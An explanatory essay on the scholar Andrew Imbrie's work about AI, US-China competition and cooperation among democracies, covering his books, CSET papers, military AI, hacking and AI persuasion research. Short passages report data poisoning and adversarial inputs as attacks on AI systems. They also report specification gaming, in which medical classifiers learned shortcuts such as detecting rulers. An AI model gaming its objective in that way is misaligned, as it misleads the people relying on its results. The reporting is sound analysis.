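# Andrew Imbrie on AI, Great-Power Competition and Democratic Alliances

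## Who is Andrew Imbrie, and how did he come to write about AI and alliances?

Andrew Imbrie is an American scholar of international relations who writes about how artificial intelligence (AI) affects power among states. He holds the Gracias Chair in Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University in Washington, D.C., and has worked for the US Senate, the State Department and the US Mission to the United Nations. With Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown specialist in cybersecurity, he wrote *The New Fire* (MIT Press, 2022), on war, peace and democracy in the age of AI. Most of his other work on the subject came out of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre Georgetown opened in 2019.

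Imbrie and his co-authors argue that the United States will do better in AI working with other democracies than alone, and that it should keep talking to its rivals while it competes with them. He came to these views from a background in diplomacy. His degrees are in the humanities and international relations, he wrote speeches for a Secretary of State, and his first book was about American decline.

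### Early career

Imbrie is the son of a US Foreign Service officer and has lived in Amman, Paris, London, Brussels and Rome, according to *Dr. Andrew Imbrie*, a profile from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that gave him a fellowship in 2018. He earned a bachelor's degree at Connecticut College and then, according to Georgetown's School of Foreign Service, a master's from Georgetown in 2010 and a doctorate in 2014.

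Imbrie joined the professional staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, which oversees the State Department and considers treaties. John Kerry chaired the committee until early 2013, when he became Secretary of State. Imbrie moved to the department that year and, according to CSET, served until 2017 on the policy planning staff, the secretary's in-house office for long-range strategy, and wrote speeches for Kerry. He then became a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy think tank, and continued to advise Kerry, who had left office. From 2016 to 2019 he also taught speechwriting at Georgetown.

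Imbrie next worked at CSET, where he was a senior fellow. Georgetown University announced in *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown* that the centre was starting with a $55 million grant from the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, which made it the country's largest centre on AI and policy. Imbrie also advised the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an independent body that Congress set up in 2018 to recommend how the United States should use AI for its defence. CSET and Georgetown both mention this role without giving dates or saying what he worked on, so there is no basis for attributing any of the commission's recommendations to him.

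### *Power on the Precipice*

Yale University Press published Imbrie's first book, *Power on the Precipice*, on 8 September 2020. The book is about what a great power should do once it can no longer dominate. Imbrie distinguishes absolute decline, in which a country loses strength, from relative decline, in which it may keep growing but others grow faster. He thinks the United States can avoid absolute decline and manage relative decline, and that the outcome depends on policy. At the launch he said the country must "adapt to changing global dynamics and compete more wisely; nothing is guaranteed", as reported in CSET's *Power on the Precipice*.

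Six chapters of *Power on the Precipice* cover six choices facing American leaders. The chapter titles below come from the contents list on Barnes & Noble's page for the book. Much of the detail comes from a review, also titled *Power on the Precipice*, by John Campbell (2021), a former US ambassador to Nigeria.

- **Core or periphery?** Which interests and partners are vital, and which are secondary? Imbrie blames the failure to draw this line for the costly wars in Afghanistan and Iraq.
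- **Butter or guns?** How much should go to research, education and infrastructure, and how much to military hardware? He leans towards the former and laments a decline in American innovation.
- **Allies or autonomy?** Should the United States keep its alliances, or shed the cost of guaranteeing other countries' security?
- **Persuasion or coercion?** He makes the case for early diplomacy, with past efforts to contain North Korea's nuclear programme as his example.
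- **People power or pinstripe rule?** This chapter is about corrupt elites, whom he sees as a cause of insurrection, above all in Afghanistan.
- **Open or closed?** Should the United States defend a liberal international order, or let regional powers carve the world into spheres of control?

On the third question, Imbrie firmly favors allies. A great power, he said at the launch, has limited resources and potentially unlimited aspirations. In his view, allies help close that gap by adding their strength to America's, and without them the United States is weaker and less safe. He closes by advising the United States to rebuild its economy at home, "link arms with its allies", set international rules and exploit the inefficiencies of authoritarian rivals. The last recommendation assumes that authoritarian government is inefficient, which he would later have to defend because of AI.

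As historical evidence, he cites Spain, Habsburg Austria and the Ottoman Empire, which all declined and recovered, and Britain, which handed its leading position to the United States in the twentieth century. The British case is a weaker guide than it looks because, as Campbell points out, the two countries shared a high culture, their elites often intermarried and their armies had fought side by side in two world wars. The United States and China have much weaker ties of culture and family, although they too were allies in the Second World War.

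Frank Hoffman of the National Defense University raised a sharper objection in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Power on the Precipice*. He wrote that an open order needs rules its members accept, and that Imbrie does not explain how it can succeed while a closed China takes advantage of Western openness, intellectual property and capital markets. The objection is fair, and it matters more for AI than for most things because research papers, software and investment all cross borders easily. Imbrie's work at CSET partly answers it. One paper there recommends that the United States and its allies gather data on unwanted technology transfer to China and coordinate how they screen foreign investments, which amounts to conceding that an open order needs some restrictions and that allies have to impose them together.

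### Data, algorithms and compute

In this view, AI was a new element of national power. Most current AI systems learn from examples. Building one takes three inputs, which Buchanan called the "AI triad" in an August 2020 CSET paper.

A navy that wants software to pick out ships in satellite photographs needs data, an algorithm and compute. The data are many thousands of photographs in which people have marked the ships. The algorithm is the method by which the program learns. Usually, the program guesses where the ships are, compares its guess with the marks, and slightly adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, to make the next guess less wrong. It repeats this a vast number of times. Compute is the chips and electricity that carry out the arithmetic.

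The quantities are large. For the language models behind chatbots, which learn by predicting the next fragment of text, a common rule of thumb is

training operations ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of text fragments in the training data. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion fragments therefore needs about 6 × 10²³ operations. One chip that sustained 400 trillion operations a second would take some 47 years over it, which is why developers run thousands of chips side by side. The inputs can also stand in for one another to a degree. A better algorithm reaches the same result with less compute, and a developer with plenty of compute can generate extra training data.

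Each input poses a different problem for governments. Data are often specific to a task, so a country with many shopping records has no advantage in finding submarines. Algorithms come from researchers, who publish, change jobs and emigrate, so a government that wants better algorithms has to attract people. Compute depends on advanced chips, which are physical goods made in a small number of factories, so a government can count them, tax them or forbid their sale.

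States want these inputs for wealth as well as war. A country that automates skilled work cheaply can grow faster and spend more on everything else, including its armed forces. Armies hope that AI will sort intelligence, guide weapons and speed up decisions, and governments can also use it to watch their own citizens. CSET researchers expected AI to change how nations create power and their motives for using that power against one another. Imbrie and five CSET colleagues found in 2021 that China and Russia each regard AI as critical to their aims at home and abroad, though China invests far more, as quoted in Breaking Defense's *STRATCOM commander warns China Russia coordination report details AI collaboration* (2021).

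Having the inputs to power does not guarantee having power. Asked at his book launch how to weigh a country's strength, Imbrie compared power to the weather, which is familiar to everyone but impossible to measure on one scale. He advised looking at trends rather than snapshots, and at intangibles such as social cohesion and morale. Power also depends on the setting, so the United States may lead globally and still look weak in the South China Sea. He singled out institutions, "which are the way we convert power into influence". He had made a similar point about technology in an essay that CSET lists under his name alone, arguing that bureaucratic politics decides whether a government absorbs a new technology. On this view, ranking countries by chips or research papers leaves out much of what counts, including alliances.

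### Government service under Biden and the Georgetown chair

Imbrie was still at CSET in May 2021, according to the author note in CSET's *Contending Frames*. By the time *The New Fire* appeared in March 2022, he was on leave from Georgetown and working in the State Department, and his co-author, Buchanan, had become an assistant director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. In the book's author note, reproduced by the Australian bookseller Abbey's, the two say that they finished the book before either entered government and that its opinions are theirs alone. The book is therefore not a statement of Biden administration policy.

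Imbrie was back at Georgetown by the autumn of 2022. He had been senior adviser on cyber and emerging technology policy at the US Mission to the United Nations, where he advised the ambassador and the deputy ambassador, according to his Georgetown School of Foreign Service profile. The profile is titled *William Imbrie* but calls him Andrew in the text. The career and the books match, so this is the same man.

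Neither Georgetown nor CSET gives the dates of his government work, describes his daily duties or names a document he drafted. The mission in New York is part of the State Department, so "serving in the State Department" and advising the ambassador may describe the same job.

No known source gives Imbrie a part in the prominent AI resolution that the United States later led at the UN, though he may have helped to prepare the ground while he was at the mission. American diplomats circulated a draft to the General Assembly in December 2023 and hoped to win over all 193 member states, as Axios reported in *Scoop* (2023). By then, Imbrie had been teaching at Georgetown for about a year. The Assembly adopted the resolution the following March, after an effort of nearly four months, according to Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, in *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake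 Sullivan* (2024).

Imbrie's chair was a fairly new kind of academic job. The Georgetown School of Foreign Service's advertisement *Gracias Family Professor of the Practice in Security and Emerging Technology* (2021) described a two-year post outside the tenure track, with teaching and administrative duties in the university's security studies programme. American universities commonly give the title "professor of the practice" to people whose standing comes from work outside the academy. Imbrie remains an affiliate of CSET and has said he builds teaching modules with its data scientists so that students can test strategic decisions against data.

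### His writing on AI, and how much of it is his

Imbrie has written almost everything of substance on AI with other people. The main texts, in order:

- December 2019: *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers*, by Imbrie and Elsa Kania, on how rival states could work together to make AI safer.
- January 2020: *The Question of Comparative Advantage in Artificial Intelligence*, by Imbrie, Kania and Lorand Laskai, on the strengths of the United States and China.
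- February 2020: *Agile Alliances*, by Imbrie, Ryan Fedasiuk, Catherine Aiken, Tarun Chhabra and Husanjot Chahal, on what democracies could do together in AI.
- August 2020: CSET's *Mainframes*, by Imbrie, James Dunham, Rebecca Gelles and Aiken, on the language of an AI "arms race" in the press.
- May 2021: *Contending Frames*, by the same four, which compares that language with other ways of describing AI.
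- August 2021: *Headline or Trend Line?*, by Margarita Konaev, Imbrie, Fedasiuk, Emily Weinstein, Katerina Sedova and Dunham, on cooperation between China and Russia.
- March 2022: *The New Fire*, by Buchanan and Imbrie, on whether AI will favour democracies or autocracies.
- October 2023: *Decoding Intentions*, by Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, on how governments and companies can make their promises about AI believable.

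Imbrie also wrote the *Foreign Affairs* essay *Privacy Is Power* with Baer and four others, and was listed first. They urged democratic allies to work together on tools that let researchers learn from large datasets without exposing the people in them. More recent work at CSET concerns "system-to-model innovation", in which improvements to a whole AI system feed back into the model at its centre.

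Imbrie wrote very little of this alone. The exceptions are *Power on the Precipice* and, going by CSET's list, two short pieces, the one on bureaucratic politics and another on how institutions will have to adapt as AI develops. We can't tell who contributed which idea to the joint works. Buchanan had already written two books on cyber operations, so he may have supplied the technology in *The New Fire* and Imbrie the diplomacy, but that is speculation. The views most safely attributed to Imbrie are those he set out under his own name in 2020 and that reappear in texts with quite different co-authors. The clearest is that allies are valuable to a power that can no longer dominate. Another is his preference for persuasion over coercion, which fits the papers on talking to rivals. He shares with Buchanan the claim that democracies can hold their own in AI against states that collect data freely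 and answer to no voters, and they made the full case for it in *The New Fire*.

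## Does AI favour autocracies over democracies?

In *The New Fire*, Buchanan and Imbrie argue that AI won't necessarily put autocracies ahead of democracies, because so much depends on how people use it. They accept that AI gives autocrats things they want, and they think the common fear that it will help dictators most is reasonable.

Buchanan and Imbrie compare AI to fire, which can cook a meal or burn down a house, according to *Book review* from the IET, the British engineering institution. They reject the common comparison to electricity because engineers tamed electricity long ago and it now runs safely in the background, while nobody has yet tamed AI in that way.

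### Why AI seems to suit autocrats

An autocrat who wants to watch a whole population needs many people to do the watching, and has to pay them and keep them loyal. Software that recognises faces and reads messages can do much of this work with far fewer people, which makes surveillance cheaper and centralises control. The autocrat can also order companies to help. Because he answers to no voters or independent courts, he may also be quicker to build weapons that kill without human approval. Ringquist (2024), in *The New Fire*, a review for the US military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, describes this last point as an assumption Buchanan and Imbrie make.

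The claim that AI favours autocracies could mean that AI helps autocrats stay in power at home, or that it makes their countries stronger against democracies abroad. Most of the evidence on surveillance concerns the first of these.

A 2022 report from the National Endowment for Democracy, summarised by Democracy Digest, found that companies based in democracies sell AI surveillance tools, as do Chinese companies. The report identified the most dystopian uses in closed autocracies, above all China, but it also warned that new surveillance powers could tip the balance in "swing states", which mix democratic and autocratic habits. *The New Fire* somewhat overlooks these countries because it describes a two-sided contest between democracies and autocracies. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, a paper from Oxford, is gloomier than the book. It argues that authoritarian actors already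 have a "power surplus" and that public agencies almost never switch on technical safeguards, such as privacy protection, by default.

### The authors' answer

Buchanan and Imbrie called the pessimistic view too fatalistic in a July 2022 article for Fast Company. They start from the premise that technology "shapes and is shaped by human choices and society", a line Ringquist quotes from the book. If that is right, no form of government has a built-in advantage. They argue that democracies can agree on common rules for using AI that secure its benefits and protect civil liberties. They also think democracies can bring AI into their armed forces and intelligence agencies without giving up their values. Above all, they say, democracies have the researchers and companies that decide where the technology goes next.

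All of this shows that democracies can compete, but a pessimist could accept it and still expect them to squabble, dither and lose. The book's argument therefore depends on its cases, which cover weapons, hacking, disinformation and the ways AI goes wrong.

### Evangelists, warriors and Cassandras

In *The New Fire*, Buchanan and Imbrie sort the people who argue about AI into three camps. Evangelists want to develop it for everyone's benefit. Warriors want it for national security as well as for science. Cassandras, named after the Trojan priestess whose true prophecies nobody heeded, think AI is less useful and more dangerous than its promoters expect. These definitions follow Diana (2022), a reader's summary of the book.

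A drone that searches an area for tanks and attacks one without consulting anybody is what diplomats call a lethal autonomous weapon. Such weapons can appeal to the warrior camp because they keep working even if an enemy jams the radio link that a piloted drone needs. Voorhees writes in *Book Review*, for the national security news site The Cipher Brief, that the warriors believe armed forces can manage the risks. They also warn that China has few moral objections to such weapons and will gain an advantage if the United States abstains.

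The Cassandras reply that nobody can manage the risks. A drone that has learned to recognise tanks from photographs may do well in tests and then attack a tractor. Some critics also think it is wrong for a machine to decide to kill, however accurate it is.

Voorhees describes the argument as mainly between these two camps, so the evangelists' view takes some guesswork. Many evangelists in the book distrust the military and would presumably refuse to work on the drone. But an evangelist could also hope that accurate machines would kill fewer civilians than frightened soldiers do.

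One person can belong to all three camps. Somebody might expect AI to cure diseases, want her country's army to have it, and think today's systems too unreliable to choose targets. Buchanan is an example. In late 2025 he told Schneider, in *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, that he had always wanted the most aggressive controls on selling chips to China, which is a warrior's position. In the same conversation he was cautiously optimistic that AI would eventually make computers safer, and thought it reasonable for armed forces to adopt AI more slowly than a start-up because lives are at stake.

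People disagree over the drone because they disagree about whether testing can find the dangerous errors in advance, whether China would hold back if the United States did, and whether it would be wrong to let even a faultless machine decide to kill. The camps don't explain much of this, since two Cassandras could give opposite answers to the last question. The name "Cassandra" also combines separate beliefs about AI's usefulness and its danger, though an AI system could be extremely useful and more dangerous as a result.

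The scheme is more useful for describing where people work. In an excerpt from the second chapter, Buchanan and Imbrie write that better algorithms brought in evangelists, who applied AI to scientific problems, and warriors inside governments, who wanted an edge over rival countries. The gap between the two groups widened as the algorithms became more powerful. That gap has practical consequences when a laboratory and a defence ministry need the same few engineers.

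### Project Maven and military-civil fusion

In 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to use software to identify people and vehicles in drone video, because its analysts had far more footage than they could watch. Google helped build it, but thousands of its employees objected to working on a weapons-related project, and in 2018 the company said it would not renew the contract. Voorhees notes that other firms also hesitated to work with the Pentagon, whereas the Chinese Communist Party can compel any company to work with the state. China calls bringing civilian technology into its armed forces "military-civil fusion".

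The contrast is the book's clearest example of an autocratic advantage, but the power to give a company orders does not guarantee useful results. Imbrie had already cast doubt on the advantage in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Bureaucratic Politics* (2019), an article he wrote alone for War on the Rocks. He pointed out that relatively little technology passed between China's commercial companies and its arms makers, which are mostly large state-owned enterprises with budgets and areas of responsibility to defend. Xi Jinping, China's leader, had set up a high-level commission to force the two sides to work together, which suggests that they weren't doing so by themselves. The United States, by comparison, had a long history of cooperation between public and private bodies.

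Six years later, Buchanan still did not know how well fusion works. He told Schneider that China is supposed to find it easier than the United States to combine public and private efforts, and that he would love to know how true this is in practice. Schneider thought it would be strange if the big Chinese technology companies were not helping the army, but neither had much evidence.

American technology companies have mostly lost the reluctance to do military work that followed Project Maven. The government won their cooperation with money, whereas China is supposed to get it by command. Maven carried on without Google. In February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons, and that summer the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

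In early 2026 Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. It is hard to imagine a Chinese company suing the army over this, so the systems do differ. But in this dispute an elected government also tried to force a company to lift limits on uses of AI that Buchanan and Imbrie associate with autocracies.

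### Bureaucracy as a limit on military AI

Even if companies are now willing to sell to armed forces, the forces may not be able to use what they buy. Imbrie examined this problem in a 2019 article. He took up the Defense Innovation Board's complaint that the Pentagon, which the board advises, has plenty of inventions but trouble adopting them. He wrote that more money and better software might help, but that bureaucratic politics matters more. Departments guard their territory, compete for budgets and resist change.

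He did not claim that this is always true. By his account, bureaucracies have less influence on decisions to use force and in crises, when people defer to the president. They have more when career officials make the decisions, when the details of a policy are still open, and when the argument is over scarce money. AI in 2019 fitted the second description well. There was no emergency, some 20 countries had published AI strategies that officials had to carry out, and most leaders knew too little about the subject to overrule their experts.

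New technology meets the most resistance when it threatens people's jobs. Imbrie, following the political scientist Michael Horowitz, compares software that sorts surveillance footage, which helps existing units do their current work, with a system that manages a battle by itself, which might replace their commanders. The US Navy tested an experimental drone, the X-47B, but declined to make it a regular programme, which Horowitz attributes to this kind of resistance. The Pentagon also took more than seven years on average to get a new system from concept to first use, a very long time in AI.

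China has the same problem in other forms. Imbrie blames entrenched interests and corruption among senior officers for the army's long attachment to mechanised land forces. Lower officials hide data that might incriminate them, and some may falsify it, so the leadership cannot rely on seeing the information the state supposedly has. Chinese leaders have complained about these "information islands" for years but have not got rid of them. This matters for the book's thesis because, in the pessimistic case, an autocracy is a single actor that carries out whatever it decides.

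The article does not show that democracies are better than autocracies at adopting AI. Imbrie concludes that the country with the most "efficient and agile bureaucracy" may pull ahead of the one with the best technology. Either a democracy or an autocracy could have such a bureaucracy.

In 2025, Buchanan worried that American companies could build the best AI in the world and other countries could still put it to better military use. He reminded Schneider that the British and French invented the tank during the First World War, but the Germans worked out how to use it in the Second.

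Recent fighting partly supports his view. The Carnegie Endowment's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (August 2026) reports that AI had greatly increased the speed and scale of American airstrikes in Iran, but had neither brought strategic success nor changed the way the United States fights. The military mostly used AI for narrow jobs, such as processing data for intelligence and targeting. Drones still needed a good deal of help from their pilots, so the debate over weapons that choose their own targets is somewhat ahead of what American hardware can do.

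Imbrie expected bureaucratic resistance to weaken in a crisis, but Carnegie found that the barriers stay high in peacetime "or even a limited war". Overcoming them at the Pentagon seems to take a bigger emergency than Iran. It is unclear whether China's army would do better, because it has not fought a major war since 1979.

### Hacking

To break into a computer network, an attacker usually has to find a flaw in its software, work out how to exploit it, and then move around inside unnoticed. AI can speed up every stage. It also gives attackers a new target. They can slip misleading examples into the data an AI system learns from, or subtly alter an image so that the system misreads it. A country that uses AI for more of its defence therefore has more to protect.

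Voorhees, who works in cybersecurity, thought *The New Fire* focused too much on attackers. He wrote that defenders already used AI more than the book suggests, and increasingly needed it because they had too much data to inspect by hand. He also thought the Cassandras had missed the argument that automated attacks could get out of control, as NotPetya did. That malicious software, released in 2017, spread far enough to cripple the shipping company Maersk.

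The technology has since moved quickly. In 2016 the Pentagon's research agency DARPA held a hacking contest for machines, which were far worse than the best humans. Buchanan told Schneider that by late 2025 a Google system called Big Sleep had found serious flaws that nobody knew about, and that Anthropic had reported an attack, which it attributed to China, in which AI carried out key parts by itself. (Buchanan advises Anthropic, as he told Schneider, but had no part in that report.) He expects defenders to benefit most eventually, because programmers with a good enough flaw-finder can run it before releasing software. He expects a difficult period before that, since many organisations ignore even today's basic precautions.

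How much a country gains from AI depends little on its form of government and more on skill, money and access to good models. It is also hard for a country with better models to keep foreigners from using them. OpenAI, for example, has reported that foreign hackers used its systems to help with their operations.

### Disinformation and persuasion

Open societies seem more vulnerable to lies because anyone can publish in them and voters choose the government. Ringquist writes that China and Russia have shown they are willing to exploit this openness to sow discord and weaken trust in leaders. In 2022 people worried mainly about deepfakes (convincing fake images, video or audio) and how social media spread them. Chatbots have since also made it possible to argue with millions of voters individually.

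AI systems are good at persuading people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people in Britain rate their agreement with a policy on a scale of 0 to 100, discuss it by text with either a human or an AI, and rate it again. The humans included 56 elite debaters, who chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat about a non-political topic did. AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. In a separate test, AI raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers did.

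AI's advantage came largely from volume. The debaters took about a minute and a half to write a 54-word reply, while AI produced 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

Other experiments also suggest that AI can persuade people. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that AI models were more persuasive than ordinary campaign advertisements. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of a conversation's persuasive effect remained a month later.

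But somebody first has to get voters to talk to the chatbot, which the researcher David Rand calls a high bar in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). Participants in the two studies that AIhub describes also knew they were talking to an AI, so the results provide little evidence about covert persuasion.

A chatbot that people already use faces fewer obstacles to persuading them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that hundreds of millions of people talk to one every week, sometimes about politics. An autocrat can block foreign chatbots and decide what domestic ones may discuss, whereas a democracy that did the same would give up some of the openness it wanted to protect. None of these experiments compared political systems, so they can't settle which gains more. They do suggest that Buchanan and Imbrie were right to treat persuasion as a serious danger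 and that fake videos are only part of it.

### When AI fails

Buchanan and Imbrie also acknowledge the Cassandras' concerns by describing how AI goes wrong. Systems that learn from human decisions pick up human bias. Amazon had to abandon software for screening job applicants because the software had learned to discriminate against women. American police have arrested innocent Black people because facial recognition misidentified them.

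AI systems are also opaque, meaning people often can't tell how they reach an answer. This can hide a third problem, specification gaming, in which a system does what its makers literally asked for but not what they meant. Mind Matters' *If AI Is Like Fire, Let’s Not Get Left With Its Ashes* quotes two medical examples from the authors' Fast Company article. One program, meant to find pneumonia in X-rays, learned to recognise X-rays from a hospital that had sicker patients than the others. Another, meant to spot skin cancer, learned to detect rulers, because dermatologists often measure the marks that worry them. Both got many answers right for useless reasons. People noticed before anyone used the programs on patients, but the authors say it is impossible to know how many similar failures have gone undetected.

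Such failures seem likely to hurt autocracies more, because journalists, courts and opposition politicians can expose a bad system in a democracy, while Imbrie's Chinese officials have strong reasons to hide one. This gives democracies an advantage where accuracy matters, as in medicine and war. Accuracy matters less for repression. If facial recognition picks out the wrong man at a protest, an autocrat may not mind much, because the arrest still frightens everyone else. AI could therefore help an autocrat control people at home even if it works badly for his army.

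### Reviews and remedies

Andrew Robinson, reviewing *The New Fire* (Buchanan and Imbrie, 2022) for *Nature*, called it "authoritative, coruscating", as quoted on the publisher's page. Ringquist recommended the book to military readers, above all for its chapters on hacking and deception. He also warned that a security crisis could start a gradual slide into abuse. He suggested that a government facing riots might hand crowd control to an autonomous system, then find that the system could not determine how much force a particular crowd called for.

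Voorhees found the book's answers even-handed and welcomed it as a corrective to alarmism, but he would have gone further. He thought Buchanan and Imbrie understated the obstacles facing Xi, and that these could easily stop China from becoming the innovator Xi orders it to be. Imbrie's own article gives this view some support, at least for the armed forces.

Voorhees also doubted the book's remedies. He wrote that the United States had already tried some of the proposals on education and immigration, and that others were politically unrealistic. This is a serious problem for the book because its optimism depends on democracies making the right choices. The problem would be less serious if democracies already had advantages that didn't depend on Congress passing such reforms.

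## What advantages do democracies have in AI, and how could they combine them?

The United States already had several advantages over China when Imbrie, Kania and Laskai (2020) compared the two countries on ten factors in *The Question of Comparative Advantage in Artificial Intelligence*. The factors include the inputs to AI (chips, data and algorithms) and what helps a country use them (skilled people, research funding and private investment). The other four are how innovative the country's economy is, how good its schools and universities are, whether it welcomes skilled immigrants, and how central it is to international research.

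Imbrie and colleagues did not judge either the United States or China to be ahead overall. They thought the United States had stronger researchers and a larger venture capital industry, but that China was training and recruiting people at a pace the United States might not match. Immigration had long helped the United States fill that gap, and they warned that restrictive American policies were putting this source of talent at risk.

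### Chips, data and algorithms

Chips were the clearest American strength, at least in the near term. American companies had nearly half of the $469 billion world market in 2018. Almost all the firms that made the machines for chip factories were American, Dutch or Japanese, and firms from Taiwan, the United States and South Korea made nearly all high-end AI chips. China reportedly planned to spend more than $100 billion over a decade to catch up. But almost 20 years after it set out to build a rival to the x86 processor, the usual design in personal computers, its alternatives were still far behind. Imbrie and colleagues thought state subsidies suited the chip industry badly because it changes quickly and each stage takes years to master.

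They also saw a weakness on the American side. Many American companies design chips and pay manufacturers in East Asia, above all Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), to make them. Chinese companies could hire the same manufacturers, and Huawei was doing so, which helped it to compete with American designers and get around American rules.

They found that neither side had a general advantage in data. China had more than 800 million mobile internet users, and data about their habits is useful for online shopping. The biggest American technology companies earned most of their revenue abroad and so had more varied users. The US military had sensors all over the world, but much of the data they collected was in an unusable form. By some accounts, the military had more detailed information about its adversaries' forces than about its own.

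Data is not "a general-purpose resource", said Jason Matheny, then CSET's director, as quoted in CSET's *R&D Funding Will Help U.S. Retain AI Lead Over China*. He was responding to the view, held by many people, that China would win on data because of its huge population and lax rules.

According to Voorhees, one of the two main themes of *The New Fire* is whether China has an advantage in AI. The book's history of game-playing machines suggests that data matters less than people assume, since DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. Buchanan had made this case directly in a 2020 *Foreign Affairs* essay, which he told Schneider urged Americans to shift their focus from data to computing power. Chatbots have since strengthened his case, because they learn largely from public text, which an American company can gather as easily as a Chinese one.

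China could still have an advantage in particular tasks. Self-play works when a computer can tell who has won, as in Go, but it doesn't teach a program to pick out a face in a crowd. A state that constantly films its citizens may well build better facial recognition, which is also the kind of AI an autocrat most wants for domestic use.

Imbrie and colleagues expected no lasting lead in algorithms because researchers publish their work and share their software. Americans wrote most of the highly cited research and the most popular programming tools, but by one forecast, China would overtake them in the top 1% of papers by 2025. Chinese experts also closely followed and translated American research, but few Americans did the same with Chinese research.

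### How a chokepoint works

A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain controlled by so few firms or countries that they can deny it to others. In October 2018 the United States sanctioned Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed Chinese company that was setting up a memory chip factory. The company lost its suppliers of American equipment, which the factory needed and could not easily replace. According to Imbrie and colleagues, the sanctions virtually forced the company to halt production. An American judge acquitted it of economic espionage in 2024.

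The same power can hurt the country that uses it. American chip companies depend on sales to China, and Imbrie and colleagues warned that overusing export controls could help foreign competitors or lead American companies to move operations abroad. They also noted that China usually got around controls quickly when the United States acted alone and substitutes existed. If a Japanese company sells a machine as good as the American one, an American company loses the sale under a purely American ban, which hardly hurts China. The United States therefore needs the other suppliers to join in.

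### *Agile Alliances*

A month later, Imbrie, Fedasiuk and colleagues (2020) set out in *Agile Alliances* how the United States could work with other countries on a "democratic way of AI", meaning AI in line with civil liberties, privacy and accountable government. They wanted it to be an alternative to digital authoritarianism, the use and export of technology for censorship and surveillance.

They started with 38 countries and jurisdictions that had a defence agreement or strategic partnership with the United States and had published or announced plans for a national AI strategy. They chose or created 84 measures and used five to 15 of them for each initiative, with weights that varied by initiative. Some measured capability, such as patents, researchers and chip factories, and others measured compatibility with American interests and values, such as internet freedom. The six countries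 with the highest average scores for each initiative became its "optimal partners".

| Aim | Initiative | Optimal partners |
|---|---|---|
| Defend | Stop leaks of sensitive technical knowledge | Germany, UK, Japan, Canada, France, Australia |
| Defend | Coordinate screening of foreign investment | UK, Germany, Netherlands, France, Italy, Japan |
| Defend | Exploit hardware chokepoints | Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Israel, Singapore, Netherlands |
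| Network | Share non-sensitive data | UK, Germany, Japan, France, Netherlands, New Zealand |
| Network | Invest in privacy-preserving machine learning | Canada, India, Germany, Australia, Japan, UK |
| Network | Make military systems work together | Canada, Australia, UK, Germany, Italy, Japan |
| Network | Launch a joint research challenge | Japan, Germany, South Korea, France, UK, Netherlands |
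| Network | Train and connect AI researchers | India, UK, Germany, France, Canada, South Korea |
| Project | Shape global norms and standards | Canada, UK, Ireland, Australia, Singapore, Japan |
| Project | Build digital infrastructure in developing countries | Germany, Japan, France, UK, Ireland, Canada |

Japan and the UK each appear in nine of the ten lists, and Germany in eight. But the UK and Germany are missing from the list for chips, where Taiwan, South Korea, Israel and Singapore come in. After adjusting for how advanced the factories were, Imbrie and colleagues found that Taiwan had about 69% of the world's capacity for making logic chips. The Netherlands had none on that measure, but it makes the machines that print circuits onto silicon with light. Taiwan and Israel appear in no other list, so a coalition of America's most familiar allies would have left out Taiwan, the most important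 chipmaker.

The scoring can also miss a country's strengths. It counted chip exports, factories and chip-printing machines, but not the parts inside those machines. The German company Zeiss makes the optics for the most advanced Dutch machines, so Germany also has a chokepoint. Singapore is a useful partner on chips, but its place in a club of democracies is doubtful.

"Optimal" also means different things in different lists. For investment screening, a country scored highly partly because Chinese companies had invested heavily in its technology sector, so the UK came first partly because of its exposure to Chinese investment. Imbrie and colleagues admit that some of the measures are crude. One counted how often a national AI strategy used the word "privacy", and the UK and India both scored zero.

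Only 15 people, from 11 countries and the European Union, completed the survey of foreign officials, and none were from Canada, India or the Netherlands. Twelve of the 15 called the United States a reliable partner on AI. Nearly 90% were interested in sharing more data with it, which is encouraging, though their answers don't commit their governments to doing so.

Many of the proposals are practical. The United States, Britain and France have already cooperated on predicting when the C-130J transport plane would need repairs, and could extend this work to other aircraft. Allies could buy cloud computing in bulk and share it among researchers. They could also create zones in which researchers move freely between countries that accept common rules against industrial espionage.

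Privacy-preserving machine learning is the most technical proposal. One version, federated learning, could let British and Japanese hospitals build a program to detect cancer without exchanging scans. Each hospital trains a copy of the program on its own patients' scans and sends back only the changes to the program's parameters. A central computer averages the changes, sends out the improved program and repeats the process. The changes can still reveal something about the patients, so engineers often add random noise, which can make the program less accurate, or encryption, which can slow the process.

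### The other side's alliances

The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Competitive Strategies for Democracy in the Age of AI* counts 52 countries with American security guarantees, five with Russian guarantees, and only North Korea with a Chinese one. But treaties are a poor guide to scientific cooperation. China and Russia, for example, declared 2020 and 2021 years of joint innovation.

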